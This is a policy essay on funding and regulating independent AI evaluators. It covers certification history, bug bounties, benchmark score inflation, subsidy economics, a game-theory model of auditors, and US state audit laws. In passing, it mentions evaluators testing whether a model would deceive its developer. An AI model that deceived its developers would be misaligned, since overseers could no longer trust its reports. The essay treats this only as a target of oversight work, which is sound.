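The security industry has decades of experience with this second problem. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under its American predecessor, the Orange Book, the National Security Agency evaluated products for the government that would rely on them. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes how Common Criteria changed this arrangement. The vendor now chooses and pays a government-licensed commercial laboratory, and a government body decides from the laboratory's report whether to grant a certificate.

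Vendors could then, as Anderson describes, shop around for a laboratory that would ask fewer questions, charge less or finish sooner. The threat of losing a licence was supposed to keep laboratories strict, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. They report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

Their most striking case is the Ingenico i3300, a card payment terminal advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The relevant standard required the terminal to resist devices that capture customers' PINs. But a criminal could capture PINs and card details by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried them unencrypted. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested the terminal, and their request for the report was refused. It emerged that a licensed laboratory had tested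 it under a scheme run by a British banking body, without the involvement of any government certification body.

The scheme had skipped the government's check, so the case is stronger evidence against untraceable evaluations than against having vendors pay for evaluations. Evaluations of frontier AI can also be hard to trace. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published safety documents sometimes don't name the outside evaluators the developers used.

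A strict evaluation can also mislead if its scope is too narrow. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, reached the highest level of a related standard, FIPS-140. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the program that enforced the banks' rules on handling keys. Researchers showed that an attacker could use that program to extract the keys. An evaluator that tests only a model could likewise miss a failure in the software around it.

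Common Criteria also has qualified defenders. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) summed up the computer scientist Richard Smith's findings with a variation on Churchill's line about democracy, calling it the worst scheme except for all the others. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, one of its biggest critics, conceded in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation brought some benefit, but said it was not cost-effective. Anderson and Moore were harsher, writing that some schemes are so badly managed that approved products are less secure than random ones (reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

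Much of this criticism comes from Anderson and his colleagues, and his own experience was limited to about half a dozen disputed cases, which were probably worse than average. Government testing also had serious drawbacks. An Orange Book evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products lagged behind the market. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that licensing alone will keep evaluators strict, though it does not show that evaluations are worthless when vendors pay for them.

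Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the same basic structure, because Anthropic chose Accenture to examine it and pays for the work. But it lacks the government licence and certificate. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic itself thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Forgoing payment from a developer removes only one source of pressure on an evaluator. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR had no fee to lose, but Anthropic's redactions still limited the detail METR could publish.

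### Penetration tests, bug bounties and benchmarks

In a penetration test, a company hires outsiders to try to break into its own systems. Penetration testers have costs like an evaluator's, because each job requires skilled people. But their customers buy for the same reasons as buyers of security software, since they want to find weaknesses before criminals do and can usually keep the report private. Tests of a developer's safeguards are similar, so developers have a commercial reason to buy at least some of them. It is much harder to sell developers an evaluation that could lead to a published finding that their model is too dangerous to release.

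Penetration testers also have settled procedures for disclosing flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher and former penetration tester, told a workshop in October 2024 that the profession has rules about whom to inform and when, according to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker. He said that when he finds a flaw in an AI system, he does little more than write a paper and put it online. If many companies have built a flawed model into their products, it is unclear whether a researcher should warn only the developer or those companies too.

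A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw under published rules. The company invites everyone at once, so testers don't need separate permission to test products that are already public. Bounties could also draw on a large supply of testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thousands of people are willing to take part in evaluating AI risks, far more than developers employ or hire. It also says that over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 calling for a legal safe harbour, like the protections security testers have.

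Bounties do not cover models that only a developer's staff can use. They also pay only for flaws, so a tester who spends a month showing that a safeguard holds earns nothing. The September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators rules out any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, and Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not earn more for finding more failures. Bounties can therefore supplement an independent evaluation, but they cannot provide a balanced judgement of a model.

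Some evaluators sell a product as well as staff time. Goodfire, for example, could offer the software platform it is using at OpenAI to other customers, which gives it better growth prospects than an evaluator that sells only staff time. These potential sales also give Goodfire a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developers it assesses.

The economics of benchmark companies are even closer to those of software. Vals can test many models with one set of questions, and Scale AI runs its own public leaderboards. But the low cost of reusing a benchmark also makes it easy for a developer to take it repeatedly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4.

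Repeated attempts can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose 27 variants each have a true score of 70, and their measured scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 27 will score about 74 on average, so a developer that publishes only that result gains about four points from luck. Benchmark companies can prevent this by limiting private attempts or publishing all of them, but their customers may not welcome either rule.

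### Whether AI flaws resemble software flaws

Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued at the same 2024 workshop that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software, according to Freedom to Tinker's account of the later sessions. He thinks flaws are unavoidable in any system, so companies should prepare to receive and handle reports of them. Ellis's company would benefit if AI developers agreed, but speakers without that interest took a similar view. Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wanted to connect the handling of AI vulnerabilities to existing arrangements for software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said secure development practices would have removed about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

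Rumman Chowdhury thinks AI evaluation is more complex than software testing. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request can produce different answers, and it is hard to identify either the harm or the mechanism behind it. These problems also make the systems hard to repair. She too has a commercial stake, since her company sells evaluations.

If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester needs roughly 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A typical software bug, by contrast, will usually reappear on demand once somebody finds the input that triggers it, and a programmer can check that a patch has removed it. Retraining a model to remove one behaviour may change others, so the evaluator has to test again.

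Ellis seems right about how to report flaws and protect the people who find them, and Chowdhury herself thinks AI evaluators can learn from security's legal protections. Chowdhury has the stronger case on measurement, especially for frontier evaluators. To judge whether a model would deceive its developer, for example, evaluators need to estimate how often it would do so and under what conditions, which a single bug report can't show.

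### Which support carries over

The kinds of grants, prizes and public investment that suit security firms should also suit the reusable parts of evaluation, such as testing software, question sets, and secure methods of inspecting a model without copying it. Each costs a lot to create and little to share. Private investors may fund products that can make money without public support, as they did for Vals, so the case for public funding is stronger for tools that evaluators would share free of charge.

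Legal protection for good-faith testers and common rules for reporting flaws would also work for AI evaluation, at least for released models. They cost the government little and let people test without negotiating with each developer. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop that existing protections for security research need to extend explicitly to problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

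Government certification of suppliers helps most where the buyer wants an accurate answer. The British police, for example, commissioned tests of live facial recognition through the National Physical Laboratory. They had a reason to find out where the system failed because they would use it themselves, even if they also hoped to adopt it. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 government and industry representatives and found that confusion about what assurance firms offer holds back demand in defence and security. They recommend certifying providers. But when developers choose their own evaluators, certification could repeat the problems of Common Criteria unless the certifying body is willing to withdraw certificates and outsiders can see who tested what.

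Venture funding and sales targets suit security firms better than evaluators that examine one frontier model at a time. These evaluators need a steady income to pay their staff, from a funder that an unfavourable report would not harm. A government that pays for this work should treat it like other public inspection, without expecting rising revenue or a return on shares. It would also have to secure access to unreleased models, by agreement or by law. Support for security firms has rarely had to include this, because customers give those firms the access they need.

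## How to test whether the market fails

An evaluator can be short of money even if the market has not failed. Many useful organisations struggle, and no government could rescue them all. Supporters of public funding must therefore show something more specific than that evaluators are few and small.

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising British public spending, is a good place to start. Officials must explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve an outcome themselves, how the spending would produce it, what would happen otherwise, and what society would gain and lose. Applied to AI evaluation, this gives four tests:

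1. A specific failure exists. Someone can name who gains without paying, what a buyer can't find out, or who is able to block a useful deal.
2. The remedy reaches that failure, through a believable chain of cause and effect.
3. The money is additional, so the result would not have happened without it.
4. The gain to society exceeds the cost.

A proposal has to pass all four tests. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, for example, argue that British assurance firms need help because future regulation is uncertain, firms don't know which products customers will want, and research is risky before demand exists. The last two are risks that investors routinely take. The government is partly responsible for the regulatory uncertainty, and could reduce it more cheaply with a clear announcement than with a grant. Their argument that assurance brings social and national security benefits is a better start,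 because those benefits go to people who don't buy it.

### A subsidy, one number at a time

Suppose an evaluation of a new model costs £1 million (all figures here are invented). It is worth £0.6 million to the developer, which would find some faults before its customers do, and £3 million to other people, who would avoid harm. The developer considers only its own £0.6 million, so it declines, even though the total value is £3.6 million. A subsidy of just over £0.4 million would make the purchase worthwhile for the developer, and society would gain £2.6 million after paying for the work, less any harm done by raising the tax. The subsidy itself does not add to the cost to society because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer.

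Now suppose the evaluation is worth £1.1 million to the developer, which would buy it without help. A £0.4 million subsidy would then be deadweight, because other people would have gained their £3 million anyway. Deadweight is hard to avoid because officials can't see what the evaluation is worth to the developer, and the developer has an incentive to understate it.

Some deadweight is tolerable if the additional evaluations bring benefits greater than the total subsidy. If the government spends £4 million subsidising ten such evaluations and eight would have happened anyway, the other two still bring outsiders £6 million in benefits. If nine would have happened anyway, the gain is only £3 million, less than the subsidy. The larger the external benefit relative to the subsidy, the less strict the additionality test needs to be.

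A damaging finding changes the result much more. Suppose the developer expects publishing it to cost £5 million in delays and lost customers. The evaluation would then be worth minus £4.4 million to the developer, so the subsidy would have to exceed £5.4 million, far more than the £3 million that others gain. The developer may also refuse access at any price. In that case, a subsidy conditional on a completed evaluation would go unspent, and a grant paid to the evaluator in advance would fund staff who had nothing to test. A voluntary subsidy will tend to fund reassuring evaluations, although outsiders often gain most from the ones developers like least.

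The £3 million gain to outsiders is also the figure that officials would know least about. They can instead calculate what the UK government's guidance calls a switching value, the point at which a changed assumption reverses the answer. Here the switching value is £0.4 million, because if outsiders gain less than that, the evaluation costs more than its total value. Officials would therefore only need to show that outsiders gain clearly more than £0.4 million.

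The result also depends on whose gains are counted. British appraisal counts benefits to UK residents. Suppose Britain is considering a subsidy for the evaluation of an American model, and Britons would receive a tenth of the external benefit. They would pay £0.4 million and gain £0.3 million, so Britain should decline. Other countries might decline for the same reason, even though their residents would together gain far more than the subsidy costs. A group of governments could solve this by sharing the cost.

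### Test methods as public goods

An evaluation is useful mostly for the model it tests, but many evaluators, developers and regulators can use a good test method. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain why private companies would invest too little in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

In their model, a benchmark score is the AI system's true quality plus a systematic bias and a random error. Halving the benchmark's validity quadruples the variance of the random error. Validity depends on the questions. A question best separates the top models when it is close to the limit of their ability, because all of them answer much easier questions correctly and fail much harder ones. A question that has leaked into training data also loses its value, because a model may have memorised the answer.

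Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its release. New questions have to be harder, and few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang studied more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. They found that tasks in the hardest quarter paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those in the easiest quarter, after accounting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that hard questions are expensive to produce, but it doesn't show whether they are worth the price.

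A company that builds a benchmark pays the full cost but receives only a fraction of the value. It stops investing when its share of the value from the next improvement no longer covers the cost, even though further work would still benefit society.

Suppose a benchmark's value in millions of pounds is four times the square root of the spending on it, also in millions. Spending £4 million maximises value minus spending, and produces £8 million of value. A company that captures a quarter of the value would spend only £0.25 million, a sixteenth as much, and produce £2 million of value. This curve is invented, and the real gap could be much smaller or larger. Esposito and Zhang assume that companies capture only part of the value, but their pay data do not measure how much.

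Benchmarks are also only partly public goods. Anyone can use a published score, but secret questions stop working once they leak. Esposito and Zhang distinguish openness about the questions, which shortens a benchmark's useful life, from openness about how it is run, including who wrote it and how its managers check for leaks. They recommend protected questions, transparent procedures and sustained public or quasi-public investment. If a government required grantees to publish every question, it would destroy much of what it had paid for. A single grant would buy a benchmark that soon loses its value.

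Keeping a test secret also lets a company charge for it, as Vals does, so public money for similar tests might replace private spending. Public money is more likely to add to private spending if it funds tests that few customers want. Software for running tests is closer to a pure public good, because sharing it does not make it less useful in the way that sharing a test does.

### Hidden quality and the Bova model

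The UK government's assurance roadmap calls the quality of British assurance "currently unclear". No existing AI assurance certificate comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

There is good evidence that evaluators' quality is hidden, but a subsidy does not solve this problem. A government that can't judge evaluators will pay careless ones along with careful ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines how different rewards would work in that situation, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy more successful peers.

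The main version has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the rewards. Every company must use an auditor. The government can't directly tell a good auditor from a bad one.

The auditor moves first and chooses high or low quality. High quality requires better tools and staff, which leaves the auditor with a net loss of 1 unit before any government reward. A low-quality auditor breaks even. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does.

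Companies see the auditor's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. They compete in pairs for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes development one and a half times as fast but brings a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out the company's gains. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company must slow to half the safe speed.

With the paper's formulas and these values, two safe companies under a bad auditor expect about 49 units each, and two unsafe ones expect only 30 each. But a safe company facing an unsafe rival expects to lose 1 unit, because it spends money on safety and loses the race, so companies tend to settle on being unsafe. Under a good auditor, a company facing an unsafe rival expects 39 units if it is safe and about 25 if it isn't, so the auditor helps mainly by deterring companies from being unsafe.

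The government then has to persuade auditors to become good ones. The table shows what each type of auditor earns when companies behave safely only under a good auditor.

| Government reward | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Flat payment of 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment of 1.2, withdrawn if an unsafe company goes undetected | 0.2 | 0 |

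A flat payment doesn't change the auditor's choice, because a bad auditor still earns 1 unit more than a good one. A bounty also fails, though it seems more efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so the auditor has nothing to catch and would lose 1 unit even if the bounty were 100. Bova calls such bounties "Adversarial Incentives". Under them, auditors learn not to invest, companies remain unsafe, and no lasting market for good audits forms.

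Bova's alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", pays auditors a reward by default but takes it back if they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. The good auditor keeps the reward because it deters such behaviour, while the bad auditor misses it and loses the reward, so the reward only has to exceed the 1-unit difference in profit. If bad auditors caught half of unsafe companies instead of none, the reward would have to exceed about 1.33.

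The paper then works out what players would learn over time. A randomly chosen player compares itself with a peer and is more likely to copy a peer that is doing better. Players also occasionally try a new strategy. Under vigilant incentives, good auditors become common but not universal. When every auditor is good, a company that is always safe earns the same as one that is safe only under a good auditor, so companies can drift towards being always safe. Auditors may then stop investing in quality, and unsafe behaviour can return.

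The market for good audits weakens when bounties make up 10% of the rewards and collapses when they make up 20%. Bova warns that reputation systems can do the same damage if they give the highest ratings to auditors who catch the most unsafe companies.

The result depends on several assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. Audits are compulsory in the model, whereas frontier developers mostly choose whether to admit evaluators. Vigilant incentives work less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the frontier market has even fewer, though reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference. The model also leaves out collusion between auditors and companies.

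The government must also find out when an auditor has missed something. If it discovered only one miss in four, a bad auditor in a simple extension of the model would keep its payment three quarters of the time, and the reward would have to exceed 4 units instead of 1 to make quality worthwhile. Some failures of frontier models may stay hidden for years. Vigilant payments therefore require the government itself to be able to monitor AI systems well, as Bova acknowledges.

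The basic version also measures social welfare by adding up the companies' own payoffs. If skipping safety work made development four times as fast, skipping it would count as better for welfare until the risk of disaster passed 75%, which is a strange standard for a technology that could harm outsiders. When Bova adds large external harms, the case for paying auditors becomes much stronger. The model is most useful as a warning about how to design payments, and its numbers should not guide a budget.

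### Few buyers and control of access

Buyers in a market with few of them have bargaining power, and a subsidy may let them pay less themselves. In the earlier example, the developer was willing to pay £0.6 million towards the evaluation. If it knows the government badly wants the evaluation, it might offer £0.3 million and wait for the government to cover the rest. A fixed subsidy would limit this, but only if officials were prepared to accept that some evaluations would not happen.

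Adan and colleagues would call control of access a structural problem because more resources won't solve it. Someone must instead change the terms on which evaluators get access.

Fairly inexpensive measures would reduce some refusals to share information. According to the UK government, companies may withhold information because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first, or don't recognise the risks of their systems. Some may also fear sharing too much when nobody has defined what an assurer needs. A standard list of information requirements would help with that last worry, but it would do little to change the mind of a developer that understands the request and expects to dislike the result.

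Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* suggests that pressure from customers and the public may give developers a reason to open their systems, but ensuring access may need more direct policy action. Customer pressure probably works best when buyers have other suppliers to choose from. A hospital choosing between several diagnostic products can insist on an evaluation, but a small firm that depends on one frontier model has little leverage.

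### Weak liability

A company has less reason to look for faults when the law does not make it pay for the harm it causes. In the subsidy example, if the developer were liable for 14% of the £3 million of avoidable harm, the evaluation would be worth £1.02 million to it instead of £0.6 million, and it would buy the evaluation without a subsidy.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a formula that shows where liability enters a company's calculation. The risk-adjusted value of an AI investment is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by a measure of the company's risk aversion.

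Suppose a bank expects £10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of £6 million, and its risk number is 0.5. After the penalty (0.5 × £6 million), the system is worth £7 million to the bank. An evaluation that reduced the standard deviation to £4 million would raise this to £8 million, so the bank should pay up to £1 million for it, without a subsidy. The bank leaves harm to other people out of this calculation unless the law or fear for its reputation makes it count that harm.

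In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point out that companies already owe a duty of reasonable care and that plaintiffs are suing AI developers over self-harm linked to chatbots. But they argue that insurers can't price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only governments can set. They favour a system of licensed verifiers, which would benefit from clearer liability, but their point about insurers doesn't depend on that system.

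Clearer law would not immediately produce an insurance market. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance "is not a ready-made lever" for increasing demand and that it mainly covers legal liability, not other kinds of AI risk. Brundage and colleagues note that early cyber insurance struggled until standard security assessments supplied enough data. Insurers may need evaluations before they can encourage anyone else to buy them, which gives governments another reason to fund shared test methods. Liability also deters less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

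### The case against public support

One objection is that the market is young rather than failing. DSIT attributes low demand partly to customers who don't understand AI's risks, the rules they must follow or the value of assurance, and experience should teach them some of this. The UK government decided that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from accrediting firms or certifying their methods, and warned that certification might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Heavy public support could have the same effect if it rewarded today's methods just because they came first.

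Awareness, reputations and common terms should improve as the market matures. But maturity won't make developers value benefits to strangers or force them to give evaluators access. Bova compares auditors that overlook new AI risks with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, which were long established by then. The market's youth is a good reason to delay permanent licensing rules, but a much weaker reason to delay funding tests that nobody else will build.

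A second objection is that private and philanthropic funding is already available, including the donations pledged to METR and the investment planned by Anthropic and Accenture. A general grant to a well-funded evaluator would probably fail the additionality test.

But donors and developers decide what their money pays for, so particular jobs can go undone even when total funding is large. Donors can also change their priorities, and a country that relies on regular inspection needs steadier funding. The objection is convincing against supporting the whole sector, but much less convincing against paying for a specific task that private funders have declined.

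Critics can also argue that the state will choose badly. Hadfield and Freedman, who want a substantial government role, concede that officials know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. Bova writes that governments may understand a new technology's risks only once it is too entrenched to change easily. The bounty, for example, looks careful with public money but achieves nothing.

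Private evaluators don't remove this problem. In Bova's model, a government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour than good private auditors with the same detection rate. It also slows companies more often in cases where the model counts risk-taking as worthwhile. Private auditors do this less because they stop investing when the reward doesn't cover their costs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulator, which can never reduce its effort in the model. Vigilant payments still need a government that can recognise a missed failure. A government without that expertise would struggle to tell whether its grants had bought anything, so some public testing staff are probably necessary even if most evaluation stays private.

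Finally, public money may drive out other funders. Suppose a government gives an evaluator £2 million and its donors respond by moving £1.5 million to other causes. Spending on evaluation rises by only £0.5 million, so each additional pound has cost taxpayers £4. The donors' money may still do good elsewhere, but that was not the purpose of the grant. If a developer withdraws the £1.5 million instead, most of the grant has in effect gone to a rich company.

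Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI evaluators. The opposite could also happen, since free testing software would let donors buy more evaluation with the same money. A government can reduce the risk by funding work that others have turned down and by requiring developers to keep paying their share.

The case for public funding is strongest for shared test methods, where the market failure is fairly clear and a grant can address it directly. Subsidies for individual evaluations are worth trying only where developers are willing to cooperate, and money alone can do little about access or liability.

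| Failure | Remedy that could reach it | What would defeat the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| External benefits | A subsidy that covers the developer's shortfall, or joint funding by several governments | The developer would have bought the evaluation anyway, or fears the result |
| Shared methods as public goods | Continuing grants for testing software and protected question sets | Published questions, a single grant with no renewal, or a private supplier already doing the work |
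| Hidden quality | Independent checks on evaluators, with payments withdrawn for serious misses | A government that can't detect misses, or bounties that reward only bad findings |
| Few buyers with control of access | Access required by law or as a condition of a government contract, with income from other funders | Money without a right of access |
| Weak liability | Clear rules on who pays for harm, supported by standard tests that insurers can use | Harms that nobody can trace, or that exceed the company's assets |

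## Whether legal duties can create enough demand

The main alternative to subsidising evaluations is to require them and make developers pay. For the invented £1 million evaluation above, worth £0.6 million to the developer and £3 million to other people, a legal duty would bring the same net gain as a subsidy, and taxpayers would pay only for enforcement. A duty could also work when a developer would turn down a subsidy for fear of a damaging finding, because the developer couldn't lawfully refuse the evaluation.

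But a duty also forces companies to buy evaluations that cost more than they are worth. If outsiders gained only £0.2 million, the evaluation would be worth £0.8 million in total and the law would waste £0.2 million each time. A law's value therefore depends heavily on whom it covers and what it makes them buy. Most of the American laws on evaluators don't require anyone to buy an evaluation.

### What the laws require

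The exception is Illinois, whose Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 7 July 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California's SB 1047 would have required similar annual audits from January 2026, according to the bill summary on Legiplex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

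The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act mostly requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, release a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents. An auditor could check much of this from documents and interviews, without testing a model. The law will therefore create more work for accounting and consulting firms than for evaluators that test whether a model can, for example, hack a bank.

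The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer that ignored the rule would probably worry more about its reputation than the fine.

California's two new laws regulate the people who sell audits. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), meaning evaluators that a government has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. The law explicitly does not require any developer to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a registry, and from 2029 nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California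 without registering. Covered audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so most capability tests probably fall outside the requirement.

SB 813 may still create a little demand through the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer would buy a $1 million audit for this reason only if it expected to save at least that much in damages and legal costs, and no court has yet shown how much weight it would give an audit. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, relies on a similar incentive. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the state may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, and that companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases.

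The federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would create much more demand. It would require the largest frontier developers to get an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also includes twice-yearly audits but would override some state AI laws. An evaluator that hires staff now for the Illinois audits is therefore taking a risk that depends on what Congress does.

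The European Union combines a legal duty with a voluntary commitment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer may skip the outside test if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It may also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one.

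The code makes an exception for developers who search for qualified evaluators and fail to find them, so demand under the code depends on supply. Where qualified evaluators are scarce, developers have an excuse not to use them, and evaluators have less income to grow. Public money spent on training or equipping evaluators in Europe could therefore lead developers to pay for more evaluations, because fewer developers could claim the exception.

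| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers buy? | What they would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | An audit of compliance and internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, with rules due in 2027 | No | An audit that may help in court |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, as a pilot | No | An assessment against state risk standards |
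| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, every six months | A check that the developer is reducing catastrophic risks |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Signatories only, with exceptions | Outside tests for systemic risks |

Adding up the rows would overstate demand, because the same few developers appear in most of them and one audit may satisfy several laws. SB 813 directs the agency to accept work done for substantially similar requirements wherever practicable.

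### California's expert group

California may soon require evaluations as well. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked for expert advice on whether to make frontier developers host an IVO in their offices.

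The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (dated 16 November), recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). This would be a far larger purchase than the Illinois audit, and it would include a right of access, which grants cannot provide.

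None of the report's recommendations are binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. In the statement quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the report, had already argued for licensed verifiers, so its recommendation of mandatory oversight is not very surprising.

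### How many evaluators a mandate would need

As an example with invented figures, a law might cover ten developers and require two assessments of each a year, with eight evaluators working for ten weeks on each assessment. That comes to 10 × 2 × 8 × 10, or 1,600 person-weeks a year. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, the assessments would need about 36 full-time evaluators.

The assumption of 80 person-weeks per assessment is not extravagant. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is roughly 100 person-weeks, and its task covers only part of what a full assessment might include. Other assumptions matter more:

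| Invented scenario | Person-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Two assessments a year | 1,600 | 36 |
| One assessment a year | 800 | 18 |
| Two assessments, each by two separate teams | 3,200 | 73 |
| Two assessments, by staff who spend 40% of their time on other work | 1,600 | 61 |
| A permanent team of eight at each developer | 3,520 | 80 |

Deadlines also affect how steady the demand is. If all ten developers had to finish an assessment in the same ten weeks, they would need 80 evaluators at once, and many of those evaluators would be idle afterwards. Illinois risks a mild version of this because its audit rule starts to apply on the same day to every developer that already qualifies. Staggering the deadlines would fix this at almost no cost.

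Developers could easily afford the work. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, including computing power and overheads, 36 of them would cost about $11 million. That is $1.1 million per developer, or about 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold. Once a law requires the assessments, there seems to be little reason for taxpayers to pay for them.

The supply of qualified evaluators is the harder constraint. Thirty-six people is most of METR's staff, and not everyone there runs evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own employees and contractors. Most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Hiring them away takes time, and independence rules slow their first assignments. AB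 1405 bars auditors from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

A law that also covered AI products in use would require far more evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine these products as well as frontier models. If 1,000 hospitals, banks and employers each needed three evaluators for four weeks a year, they alone would require 12,000 person-weeks a year, or about 273 full-time evaluators. These evaluators would need knowledge of medicine, lending or employment more than of frontier models, so some would come from a different pool of workers. Recruiting them would still take more than a few months.

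### New York's hiring law produced few audits

New York City has already tried requiring companies to buy AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit is narrow and mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no pass mark.

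Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

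The city also did little to check compliance with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place.

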